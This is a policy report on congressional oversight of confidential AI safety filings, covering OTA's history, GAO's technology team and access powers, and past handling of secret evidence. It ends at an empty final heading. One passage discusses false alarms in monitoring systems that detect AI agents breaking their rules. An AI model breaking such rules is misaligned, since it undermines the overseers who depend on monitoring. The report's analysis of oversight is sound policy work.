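Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the office by funding it again, without a new law to create it. Some members have tried this, and Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) describes the House votes that failed in 2017 and 2018.

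### Why OTA?

Graves and Schuman, who want Congress to create a successor to OTA, think Congress abolished it far more for the symbolism of the cut than because of any complaint about its work. The best evidence for this is the testimony of David Mason of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, at a House hearing in April 1995. He said OTA did "good work and useful work", but argued that Congress should abolish it anyway to gain the moral authority to cut other agencies.

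Some Democrats also wanted to save money by closing OTA. Senator Harry Reid called it a luxury that Congress could no longer afford. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who served on OTA's board, replied that the office saved more than it cost. He said one OTA study of computer purchases had saved the Social Security Administration $368 million, enough to run OTA for more than 16 years at its peak budget. He also credited OTA's warnings about a synthetic fuels programme with helping to save $60 billion. It is harder to credit OTA with the $60 billion, because Congress also had other reasons to cut the programme.

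Critics also thought OTA was too slow. A Congress lasts only two years, so a committee that asked for an 18-month study in its first autumn might not get it before the next election. The explosives report took eleven months, though the senators had asked for it in three. But a good assessment could remain useful for years. After someone mailed anthrax to Congress in 2001, legislators cited a 1993 OTA report on biological weapons, six years after Congress closed the office. Committees could also consult OTA's staff between reports.

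At the 2019 hearing, Frank Lucas, the science committee's senior Republican, recalled that many in his party had thought OTA duplicated other agencies. Cato Unbound likewise argues that OTA fell because it hadn't set itself apart from its competitors. Its work did overlap somewhat with that of the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies, which also advised Congress on science. But the research service mostly wrote shorter summaries of existing work, and the academies' reports usually sought a consensus. OTA included people with opposing views in its studies and showed Congress where they still disagreed. The committee's Democratic chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, said that nobody had fully replaced OTA, which suggests that other agencies hadn't already been doing the same job.

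Lucas also said that many Republicans believed OTA had strayed from its nonpartisan purpose. Critics had accused it of partiality since the 1970s, and some Republicans resented its studies of President Reagan's missile defence plans. Yet a 1993 study by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. The New Republic reported that in a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half of respondents called it very useful and none called it "not useful". The charge of bias probably made OTA easier to attack, but it doesn't explain why four Republicans who knew its work well, Hatch, Stevens, Grassley and Houghton, tried to save it.

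OTA's biggest weakness was that few members depended on it. Only committee chairs, the board and the director could request a study, so most members had never commissioned one. The committees that used OTA were also facing large cuts. From 1994 to 1996 the Government Accountability Office lost about 20% of its staff and the Congressional Research Service about 13%, but both survived. Any member could ask the research service a question, so closing it would have hurt every office in Congress.

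Good work was not enough to protect OTA. A reviewer of Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, a book about OTA's success and demise, concluded from it that "neutral competence" is necessary in policymaking but not sufficient. The politics of 1995 made OTA an easy target, but the votes were close and its closure wasn't inevitable. If five more senators had supported Hollings, the motion to kill his amendment would have failed, and both chambers might have gone into the final negotiations wanting to keep OTA.

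### Would OTA's method work for confidential AI filings?

OTA was good at finding the assumptions behind technical disputes. In the explosives case, it showed that manufacturers and ATF disagreed about costs partly because they were pricing different programmes. A similar office could explain to legislators why METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon were so far apart. It could also describe Congress's options without recommending one, so that both parties could use its work.

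The polygraph calculation also applies to AI safety. Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring system is 95% accurate at telling whether an AI agent has broken its rules. If agents break the rules in one run out of 1,000, the system will raise about 50 false alarms for every real one. A legislator would then want to know how many alarms the company's staff can investigate each day, and which ones they ignore.

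OTA worked mainly for committees. This rule weakened it politically but would help in overseeing AI regulators, because committees have the best chance of obtaining a developer's trade secrets. OTA's permanent staff could also have compared each quarterly filing with years of earlier ones.

But OTA's usual pace would be far too slow for individual filings. During a typical 18-month study, a developer would send about six quarterly risk summaries, and the model described in the first might no longer be in use by the end. Even during a review as short as OTA's nine-month polygraph study, three summaries would arrive. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could expire after 45 days, before even a review that short was finished.

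OTA also relied heavily on other people's research. It did some original work, such as experiments on bombed cars, but it called those tests very limited, and they supplemented a large body of existing research. OTA could compare ten studies of polygraphs in real investigations, but for an unreleased AI model, the developer's own tests may be the only evidence. An office that wanted to check those tests would need access to the model and staff who could run new ones.

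Confidentiality would cause the most trouble for OTA's system of outside review. Du Pont and its competitors could serve on the explosives panel because OTA planned to publish its findings. On a panel about one developer's unreleased model, the equivalent experts might work for rival companies. The developer would have good reason to object to them, even if they signed nondisclosure agreements, but excluding them would remove some of the people best able to spot a mistake.

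An office that handles secret material could still publish some of its work. OTA could issue classified reports, and it sometimes left dangerous details out of public ones. In the explosives report, it discussed whether criminals would switch to blasting agents but deliberately left out how to make a bomb from them. A modern office could publish a long assessment of how developers test for loss of control, what those tests can miss and which results should worry a legislator. Committee staff could use it as a guide to the filings they aren't allowed to share.

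## How far does the Government Accountability Office fill the gap?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It has nearly 3,000 employees, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*, and its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term. In 2002, seven years after OTA closed, GAO began doing its own technology assessments. It is now the nearest thing Congress has to a successor to OTA, and it has a legal right to inspect the records of the agencies that would hold AI developers' filings.

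### How the science team grew

GAO hired its first chief scientist in 2008 and set up a separate team for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) in January 2019. That October the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress chartered to advise on how government works, found four gaps in the help Congress got with science. Congress needed more short and medium-length reports, informal advice, introductions to outside experts, and early warning about new technologies. The academy recommended that Congress strengthen its existing agencies and create an advisory office. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) claims that GAO has since "substantially closed" the gaps, but this is the agency's assessment of its own work.

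Published figures for STAA's size vary because the team grew so fast. It had 49 people in fiscal year 2019, 116 in 2021 and 157 in 2023. By the end of fiscal 2024 it had 166, more full-time employees than OTA had at its peak. GAO expected the team to reach 175 a year later if Congress provided the money, but GAO as a whole has been shrinking since then. If STAA lost staff at the same rate as the rest of the agency, it would have about 150 people in fiscal 2027.

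STAA's employees hold more than 100 advanced degrees, including 42 PhDs, in fields such as microbiology, nuclear physics and aerospace engineering. Many of them would be more useful on a biosecurity filing than on a test of an AI agent. The team's Innovation Lab works most directly with AI. It had 15 staff in early 2025, including eight data scientists and three technologists, who mostly build tools for GAO's auditors, such as a generative AI system that searches the agency's own information. People who have adapted a language model could follow a developer's filing better than most congressional aides could, but they may never have spent weeks trying to make a frontier model misbehave.

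### What Congress gets from it

The table gives GAO's own figures, which run to February 2025 except for those on consultations. The times for technology assessments come from two studies of generative AI described below.

| Type of help | How long it takes | How much STAA has done |
|---|---|---|
| Technical consultation | As little as 24 hours | Over 90 in 2024 |
| Two-page explainer | Usually 3 months | 53 since 2019 |
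| Technology assessment | About 5 months and 17 months in two cases | 32 since 2019 |
| Audit of a federal science programme | 3 months at the fastest, often much longer | 67 since 2019 |

Consultations come closest to what a committee with a new filing would need. In July 2024 GAO's experts commented on a draft AI bill for a committee chair in less than 24 hours. They advised another committee continuously for six months while it prepared several AI bills. Before a hearing on risky biological research, they briefed the chair's staff and drafted questions for the witnesses. STAA could presumably do the same for a hearing with an AI developer. But most of GAO's examples involve draft bills, public data or general briefings, and reading a company's unpublished test results overnight would be harder.

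The team's longer studies have mostly covered other subjects. In April, GAO's acting head listed 44 technology assessments that the agency had finished or begun since 2019 (Brown, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Eight have artificial intelligence in their titles, and half of those are about medicine or forecasting natural disasters. None of the 44 titles mentions loss of control or the testing of frontier models. The team's closest study, on AI and cybersecurity, began in May 2026. It covers, among other things, how AI has affected what attackers can do, according to *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in the project database of EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology advisers.

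### One assessment from request to publication

On June 22, 2023, Senators Ed Markey and Gary Peters asked GAO for a detailed assessment of the potential harms of generative AI and how to reduce them, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2023). GAO seems to have agreed within about a week, judging by FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*. It began work on the part covering environmental and human effects in November, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence*, and published that part on April 22, 2025, 17 months after starting and 22 months after the senators' request. GPT-4 was three months old at the time of the request, and newer models had overtaken it by the time GAO published.

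For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), GAO's researchers interviewed government officials and people from industry and universities, and held a meeting of experts, according to 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water*. The GAO report says companies generally weren't disclosing how much energy and water their generative AI used. It also identifies five risks to people and society, including systems that give false information or help someone do harm. But GAO said it was hard to be definitive about these risks, partly because the technology was changing so quickly and partly because "private developers do not disclose some key technical information".

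Like OTA, GAO offered options rather than a single recommendation. To address environmental effects, policymakers could leave things as they were, seek better data from companies, or encourage more efficient models and equipment. To address effects on people, they could also leave things as they were, encourage developers to use existing risk-management frameworks, or help industry share good practice and set standards. GAO gave the drawbacks of each option. For example, companies might refuse to release data they considered proprietary, and testing under the frameworks might be expensive and still miss problems.

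Senator Markey welcomed the GAO's findings and urged colleagues to pass his bill on AI's environmental impact, according to his office's *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025). He had introduced the bill in February 2024, more than a year before the assessment came out.

GAO can work faster on a narrower question. Between June and October 2024, it assessed how companies train and deploy generative AI and interviewed developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*. GAO says that in another assessment it combined company interviews with published documents such as model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. So in these studies GAO relied largely on what the developers chose to disclose. If GAO could get confidential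 filings, they could fill in much of what the developers left out.

### Could GAO read a developer's filing?

The law mostly supports GAO's access to agency information. Section 716 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code requires agencies to give GAO the information it needs about their activities and lets it inspect their records. That should include a report that a developer sent to the Commerce Department, even if it contains trade secrets. GAO must keep a record as confidential as the agency's head must, and GAO employees face the same penalties for leaking it as the agency's employees. The section doesn't authorize GAO to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could ask to see what the auditors found.

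If an agency refuses to give GAO a record, the comptroller general can write to the agency's head, who has 20 days to answer. GAO can then report the refusal to the president and Congress, and sue after another 20 days. It can't sue if the president has designated the activities involved as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or if another law specifically exempts the record from GAO's access. It also can't sue if the president or the White House budget director certifies that the record falls under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and that releasing it could substantially impair the government's operations.

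A developer's own risk summary probably wouldn't qualify for such a certificate, but a memo by Commerce officials explaining why they decided not to act on the summary might, because it records internal deliberation. GAO could then get the company's evidence but not the regulator's reasoning, which an overseer also needs.

GAO rarely goes to court over records. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for information about his energy task force, but a judge ruled that GAO lacked standing to sue, and it didn't appeal. Congress passed a law in 2017 confirming that GAO may sue. An agency that expects GAO not to sue can still fail to answer, as several did in 2026.

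In September GAO finished an 18-month audit of how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in 2025, had used six agencies' computer systems. One of the six, the Commerce Department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), wouldn't say whether DOGE had followed its security rules. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. GAO replied that it had "ample statutory authority", according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, but it still didn't get the answers.

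An Under Secretary of Commerce could use the same argument to deny GAO access to AI filings. The argument will be less useful from January 2027, when Democrats who have been ranking members become chairs. But a chair's request wouldn't have overcome every objection in the DOGE audit, because three other agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information.

The White House has been no more forthcoming. MeriTalk's *GAO Says Missing Records Obscure DOGE Ethics, Disclosure Compliance* reports that in another DOGE audit, the Executive Office of the President didn't respond to GAO's requests for training records and financial disclosures, and that 10 of the 25 agencies GAO approached didn't provide what it wanted in time. Officials at Commerce's AI testing centre have reportedly been answering to a White House office, and if test results move there too, GAO may find them harder to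 get.

GAO's next leader could also decide not to sue. On December 1 a Senate committee voted 8 to 7 along party lines to advance Trump's nominee for comptroller general, Eric Ueland, the deputy director for management at the White House budget office. The full Senate has yet to vote. According to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, the White House bypassed the congressional commission that normally proposes candidates, and 540 former GAO employees signed a letter objecting. Peters says the budget office has refused to cooperate with GAO's audits while Ueland has worked there. Ueland told senators he would be nobody's "stooge". If the Senate confirms him, he will decide whether GAO sues an administration he recently worked for, and his term will extend through several later administrations.

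### Classified records

Clearances are less of an obstacle for GAO than for a House member's office. GAO has audited secret weapons programmes for decades and has employees with the necessary clearances. A committee could ask GAO for a cleared auditor to read a classified AI test report, though that auditor might know more about weapons than about language models.

Intelligence agencies have resisted GAO for much longer than the current administration has. In 1962 GAO gave up auditing the Central Intelligence Agency because it had so little access. In 1988 the Justice Department advised that Congress had excluded GAO from intelligence oversight by leaving it to the intelligence committees. Congress pushed back in 2010 by ordering the Director of National Intelligence to write rules for GAO's access. The resulting 2011 directive told agencies to cooperate with GAO in general but still restricted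 reviews of core intelligence work.

The source of the information in an AI filing would therefore affect GAO's access to it. GAO would have a strong claim to see a developer's account of how someone stole its model's weights. If a spy agency had added evidence about which foreign government was responsible, GAO might get the report without that evidence.

GAO may also be unable to judge a filing without testing the product it describes. In one earlier audit, GAO bought 12 prenatal supplements and had a laboratory test them, and 11 didn't fully match their labels. GAO can't buy an unreleased AI model, and Section 716 gives it access to agency records but not to a developer's computers. To repeat a developer's test, it would need the company's cooperation or a new law.

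### What the FRONTIER Act would ask GAO to do

Section 7 of the FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report annually to the House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce committees on the market for independent verification organizations, the outside bodies that the largest developers would have to hire. GAO would examine how independent these organizations are from the AI industry and recommend ways to keep them independent, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The bill wouldn't assign GAO to read safety filings.

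Suppose only three organizations obtain licences and one of them gets 80% of its revenue from a single developer. GAO could find this out from contracts and accounts, which is familiar work for auditors, and could warn Congress that the organization can't afford to lose its client. It wouldn't need to know anything about AI testing. But a financially independent organization might still do a bad job, for example by testing an outdated version of the model or giving up after 50 attempts. To discover that, GAO would need someone who could read the assessment and judge whether the tests were any good.

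A committee could ask GAO for a deeper audit without the FRONTIER Act. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Targets AI, Cybersecurity Oversight in New Strategic Plan*, GAO already intends to spend part of fiscal 2027 to 2032 evaluating how well AI policies and regulatory frameworks work. It also wants to streamline the hiring of AI specialists.

### Fewer people for more work

In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a plan to cut GAO's funding by about half. CSRL's *OTA*, a page from a group that wants to revive OTA, puts the cut at 49%, while FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* puts it at 40%. Congress didn't enact the cut, and GAO's appropriation for fiscal 2026 was $811.9 million, the same as the year before.

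A flat budget supports fewer staff when pay and health insurance costs rise. By March 2026 GAO had lost almost 200 employees, many of whom took offers to retire early or leave. Brown asked Congress for $860 million for fiscal 2027, an increase of 5.9%. Even that would fund only 3,210 full-time posts, 4.2% fewer than in 2026 and about a tenth fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. She warned House members that, with fewer staff, GAO might take longer to start new work. Such delays are a particular worry for AI because GAO took four months to begin the generative AI assessment even before these losses.

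### Is an audit agency the right place?

The best argument for relying on STAA is that it already exists, while a new office would have to find money, staff and secure rooms. GAO says it had responded to every congressional request on science and technology as of February 2025. It also works for both parties, and Congress would find it hard to do without GAO's auditors. This gives STAA protection that OTA never had, although the 2025 proposal suggests that protection is limited.

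But the habits that make GAO's audits trustworthy also make it slow. Its staff check every fact in a technology assessment, and then federal agencies and outside experts review it. This process makes sense for a report that will guide policy for years, but not for a quarterly risk summary that few people may read. Informal consultations are quicker because they skip much of it.

GAO also has limited time to look ahead. Requests and legal mandates from Congress take up at least 95% of its resources, and mandates come first. Its early-warning papers on new technologies look about ten years ahead. GAO published the first only in November 2024, on gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. The second, in April 2026, covered brain implants, general-purpose robots and the removal of debris from orbit. Neither paper would tell a legislator how AI agents behave in tests, though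 someone at GAO may well be following this. Some members of Congress want to make STAA permanent by law, which would protect the team but wouldn't speed up its work.

GAO's pace would matter least if it audited the regulator instead of trying to keep up with the developers. It could review a year of incident reports to see how soon someone at Commerce read each one, what that person asked the developer, and whether anything happened as a result. It could publish most of the answers without revealing company secrets. If officials had left a third of the reports unread for a month, any member of Congress would understand the problem without a specialist's help.

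## How have legislators handled secret technical evidence before?

Since 1946, members of Congress have overseen nuclear weapons, missile defence and intelligence programmes with the help of secret technical documents that most of their advisers couldn't read. To judge this evidence, they have tried a powerful committee with its own experts, a classified study by a support agency, a panel of outside scientists, and reading rooms open to every member.

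### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, to run the nuclear programme. The same law set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the AEC. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The committee could therefore expect to hear about documents it didn't know existed, whereas committees under the FRONTIER Act would need to know about a document first.

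Congress strengthened the powers of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1954, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004). The Defense Department now also had to keep the committee informed about its atomic work, and every other agency had to provide any information on atomic energy that the committee requested.

The committee also had enough staff to use the information it received. It employed about 20 people on average, while the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. It could hire consultants, set their pay and borrow the AEC's own specialists. Members could serve for as long as they liked without giving up their other committees, so many stayed for years. Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, who joined in 1946, were still members in the 1960s.

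This expertise took time to build. The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began pressing a cautious AEC to expand its programmes. William Borden, who ran the staff during much of this change, was a lawyer rather than a physicist, but he had years of access to the evidence and could ask scientists about it.

Consulting scientists was risky. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret document about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington. The committee's staff had written it and sent it to him to check. President Eisenhower was furious about the loss, and investigators never found the document.

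The committee used its access to influence decisions before officials made them. From 1951, for example, the AEC had to put any plan to share secret atomic data with another country before the committee for 30 days. One scholar credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from opposition within the Navy. Congress usually accepted its recommendations, partly because few other members knew much about the subject.

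Members of Congress outside the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had little chance to learn about atomic weapons. The joint committee could see data that no other committee could, and from 1954 it could classify information itself. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

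Symington was shocked by how close the committee was to the people it oversaw. He was particularly disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and wanted billions of dollars for more nuclear ships. Another member, Representative Craig Hosmer, had complained in 1960 that nobody quite knew which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC.

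By the 1970s critics were more worried about nuclear power stations. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had long shared its enthusiasm. In 1976 Common Cause, an advocacy group, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress had already split up the AEC, and it abolished the committee in August 1977.

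The charge that the committee promoted nuclear technology is hard to dismiss, since some of the evidence comes from its own members. The committee understood the technology well and wanted the programme to grow, and its members began to question that goal only in the early 1970s. Few other legislators could have challenged it sooner, because the committee had kept its evidence from them.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy still has a mixed reputation. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks proposed it as a model for overseeing intelligence. A senior Republican Senate aide, who was arguing against a new joint committee, told Roll Call that the old one "wasn't really that effective" (*Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, 2004). However, the Congressional Research Service reported that observers had universally regarded it as among the most effective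 committees in congressional history.

Congress preserved the atomic energy committee's best-known legal right, which was to be kept "fully and currently informed". The energy secretary and the nuclear safety regulator still owe this duty to the relevant committees, and the intelligence committees' founding rules use the same words. The research service asked whether those committees were failing to use this power properly or whether the power itself was no longer effective. The requirement worked for the atomic energy committee partly because officials knew that the committee could block their plans and that its staff would probably notice if they left something out.

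### OTA and missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon known as "Star Wars". OTA usually drew mostly on open evidence, but now had to assess weapons whose designs and likely weaknesses were often secret.

In 1984, OTA published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. Carter had access to classified material but kept the paper unclassified. He concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to guide national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused after outside reviewers supported it.

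Michael Warner's *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984), from the Heritage Foundation, claimed that OTA's reviews of Reagan's defence plans might have compromised national security. It reported that Senator Orrin Hatch had asked the Senate Ethics Committee to look into OTA's operations. Hatch evidently changed his mind, since he tried to save the office in 1995.

In its funding law for fiscal 1986, Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for a more detailed study of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in classified and unclassified versions. It wanted to know whether SDI was technically feasible, whether it could survive a Soviet attack, and whether anyone could write the software. Congress received the classified report in August 1987, and OTA released the public version, *SDI* (1988), in May 1988.

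OTA's staff must have had clearances to write the classified report, though the published list of advisers doesn't show which of them were cleared. The 18-member advisory panel included executives from the defence companies Hughes and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from nuclear weapons laboratories, and Gerold Yonas, who had been SDI's chief scientist. It also included David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel in 1985 because he believed nobody could make SDI's software trustworthy. The SDI office's chief scientist at the time attended as an observer.

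The first phase of the proposed system would have put hundreds of satellites in orbit, each carrying about ten small rockets to hit Soviet missiles as they rose. Thousands of ground-based rockets would then have attacked the surviving warheads in space. On optimistic assumptions, OTA thought the United States might deploy this phase between 1995 and 2000. The system might then destroy between a few and "a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads.

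The satellites themselves would have been vulnerable. By the mid-1990s, OTA wrote, the Soviet Union could have large numbers of nuclear-armed rockets that could fly straight up and attack them, along with decoys to confuse their defences. The Soviets might also attack while the United States was still putting the satellites in place. SDI officials said they could protect the system, but OTA found that neither they nor their contractors had seriously studied what would happen if both countries had comparable defences in space and each might gain by attacking first.

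The software problem was harder to solve by adding equipment. Engineers had made other huge systems, such as the long-distance telephone network, dependable by running them for years and fixing faults as they appeared, but nobody could rehearse a full nuclear war. OTA therefore saw a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It arbitrarily defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance.

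SDI officials replied that they could test the software adequately. They pointed out that the military had deployed other systems, including the Minuteman missile, without testing every part together. OTA explained that by "significant" it meant a chance of failure large enough to take seriously, and it did not claim to have calculated that chance. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) used similarly cautious wording when it reported that the software "might fail", but supporters of SDI complained that other newspapers had exaggerated.

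A legislator who couldn't read computer code could still use this finding to ask how the Pentagon planned to test the software and whether any comparable system had worked the first time. The same questions would apply to an AI developer that had tested its safeguards only in simulations.

### What the Pentagon withheld

OTA wanted to publish an unclassified version soon after it delivered the secret one, but the Defense Department had to agree on what was safe to release. The talks made little progress until the SDI office intervened in late November 1987. They continued until the end of March 1988, seven months after OTA had finished its classified report.

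OTA and the SDI office reviewed the whole text and agreed on a version that both considered unclassified. The Defense Department still refused to release the last three chapters, which covered ways the Soviet Union might evade, attack or wear down the defence. OTA said the chapters contained none of the specific detail that would help an adversary, and that the refusal "stifles rational public debate".

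OTA published the chapters' tables of contents and put their main conclusions in its summary. The public could read that Soviet weapons might badly damage the system, but couldn't check the analysis behind that conclusion. OTA based its account of possible Soviet responses on outside specialists and its own technical work. It didn't ask for the intelligence agencies' official judgments, so even the classified version didn't summarize everything the government knew.

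Outsiders can't tell from the public report whether the Pentagon's secrecy was justified. There is some reason for suspicion, because the Pentagon objected to releasing the part of the study most damaging to a programme it wanted to build. But the office that ran the programme helped OTA publish most of the report, including its harsh findings on software, so not all the officials involved wanted to suppress the criticism.

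The United States never deployed the system. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less money than Reagan requested, and the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 the Pentagon renamed the programme's office and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. OTA's study gave sceptical members better arguments, but its effect is impossible to separate from these events.

### The Technical Advisory Group

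Congress has also gotten advice from scientists without setting up an office for them. In 1997 the Senate Intelligence Committee established an independent panel called the Technical Advisory Group. By 2018 it consisted of consultants, prominent scientists, technical experts and former intelligence officials who did specialized work for the committee. Panel members who worked on classified subjects would have needed clearances, but they didn't have to leave their jobs to join the Senate's staff.

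The committee decides what to ask, and the advisers study the problem and report back. In its first two years, the group produced reports on the future of SIGINT (the interception of communications and other signals) and HUMINT (intelligence from human sources). Both titles appear in the Senate Intelligence Committee's record of its work in 1997 and 1998. According to press accounts from 1999, the advisers worried that the National Security Agency (NSA) was falling behind as communications moved to fibre-optic cables and stronger encryption. The group's reports don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't judge how good the advice was.

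The group's best-documented work used data from private companies. After the 2016 election, Facebook, Twitter and Google gave the committee data on accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose staff had posed as Americans online. The committee had no staff who could analyse millions of posts, so it gave the data to advisers at Data for Democracy, Graphika and the Oxford Internet Institute. They produced two reports, which the committee released on December 17, 2018.

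This case is probably the closest precedent for AI filings. A committee obtained evidence held by companies, and specialists searched it for patterns that the companies might have missed or preferred not to emphasize. The committee could publish much of what the specialists found because the data concerned social media rather than secret government work.

The analysts still depended on the companies for data. According to one of the two reports, none of the platforms seemed to have handed over all its relevant data. Good statisticians could find a pattern in the posts Facebook supplied but couldn't count the ones it had left out. A committee that borrowed AI experts would have the same problem if a developer sent only its best test results.

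The group was active until at least 2018, but it is unclear whether it still meets. This arrangement is cheap and lets a committee choose different experts for each subject. But a group that meets only when the committee needs it won't necessarily notice a change from one quarterly filing to the next.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war with Iraq, Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a formal assessment of Iraq's weapons. The intelligence agencies wrote the assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, in about three weeks. It was more than 90 pages long and reached Congress at the start of October, about ten days before the votes. Every member could read it in a secure room, but most members' personal aides could not.

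Few members of Congress seem to have read the full classified version of the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs. In 2004, congressional aides who guarded the copies told the Washington Post that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary.

That count is weak evidence for an exact number. Unnamed aides gave it a year and a half later, and they couldn't know how carefully anyone had read the estimate. They may also have missed members who saw it elsewhere. More than six senators later said they had read it, but by then the war was unpopular, which gave them a reason to say so. Most members still probably voted without reading the full estimate, since several prominent senators said they had relied on briefings.

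The estimate's most technical dispute was about aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of them, and the CIA thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which can make uranium suitable for a bomb. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outward, leaving more of the lighter, more useful ones near the middle. The spinning part, the rotor, has to be light, strong and very precisely made.

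The Energy Department, whose laboratories had experience building centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else. They were 81 millimetres wide, the size Iraq already used for the bodies of its artillery rockets. Their walls were 3.3 millimetres thick, about three times as thick as those of the early centrifuge rotors the CIA used for comparison. Iraq could have adapted the tubes, but building a centrifuge that way would have been difficult.

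The CIA and its supporters replied that Iraq was demanding more precision than rockets needed, and paying too much. The Energy Department's specialists knew that some conventional rockets used the same strong alloy and similarly precise parts. The State Department's intelligence office agreed with them that the tubes were probably for rockets. It also doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, which the Energy Department accepted on other grounds.

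The five-page summary noted the Energy Department's view and set out the State Department's dissent, so members could find this disagreement without reading 90 pages. An unclassified paper released a few days later said only that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes, without naming their agencies. Its readers couldn't have known that the doubters included the government's own centrifuge experts.

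A well-briefed generalist with no knowledge of alloys could have used the summary to ask which agencies had people who had built a centrifuge, and what those people thought. But she would have had to notice one line of dissent in an otherwise confident document, and she couldn't have shown the document to her usual advisers.

Congress authorized the war by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. The Senate Intelligence Committee spent much of the next Congress investigating what had gone wrong and published its report in July 2004 (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Committee Activities*, 2006). The committee found that the evidence available before the war pointed towards rockets. American inspectors in Iraq reached the same conclusion that autumn and found no revived nuclear programme.

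More careful reading might not have changed the vote. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, read the estimate and opposed the resolution, but partly because he thought the resolution did too little about other terrorist threats. Members also had to consider chemical and biological weapons. The agencies disagreed less about those weapons, and were also largely wrong about them.

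### The telephone records papers

From 2006, the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls under section 215 of the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The law let the government demand business records "relevant" to an investigation. A secret court accepted that almost all call records could be relevant because the agency needed the whole collection to search for a suspect's contacts.

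In December 2009, with Section 215 due to expire, the administration sent the intelligence committees a classified five-page paper on the programme and asked them to make it available to every member of Congress. Both committees invited their colleagues to read it before Congress extended the law for a year in February 2010.

The administration sent an updated paper in February 2011. The Senate committee again invited all senators to read it, but the House committee didn't offer it to the other representatives. The House held classified briefings instead. In May Congress renewed the law for four more years.

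In August 2013, after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme to the public, Representative Justin Amash pointed out that members first elected in 2010 had arrived too late for the first paper, and that the House committee had never offered them the second. The administration had said that Congress was fully informed, which was much closer to the truth for the Senate than for the House. The House committee's defenders replied that members could have attended the briefings. But a member who didn't already suspect that the NSA was collecting almost everyone's call records might not have known to attend, or what to ask.

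The papers were easier to understand than the Iraq estimate, and a member with no technical training could have followed their main points in ten minutes. They stated plainly that the agency collected records in bulk on a very large scale, that analysts never looked at most of them, and that the agency had broken the court's rules by mistake.

She would have had more trouble judging whether the programme worked, because the papers gave little evidence for their claim that it was valuable. Checking that claim would have meant going through past terrorism cases to see whether investigators could have obtained the same records with an ordinary order for one suspect's phone.

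In August 2013 President Obama announced the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, an outside panel of five people that included a former deputy director of the CIA. By December it had concluded that the phone records the government collected in bulk had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could have obtained what they needed with conventional orders. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

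Members gave different accounts of what they had known. Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House, said he had never intended it to allow this. The first paper had been available to him as a member of Congress in 2010. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, had understood the programme well enough to warn in May 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the law. But he couldn't explain what he meant to the public, or to an expert without a security clearance.

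### How AI filings differ

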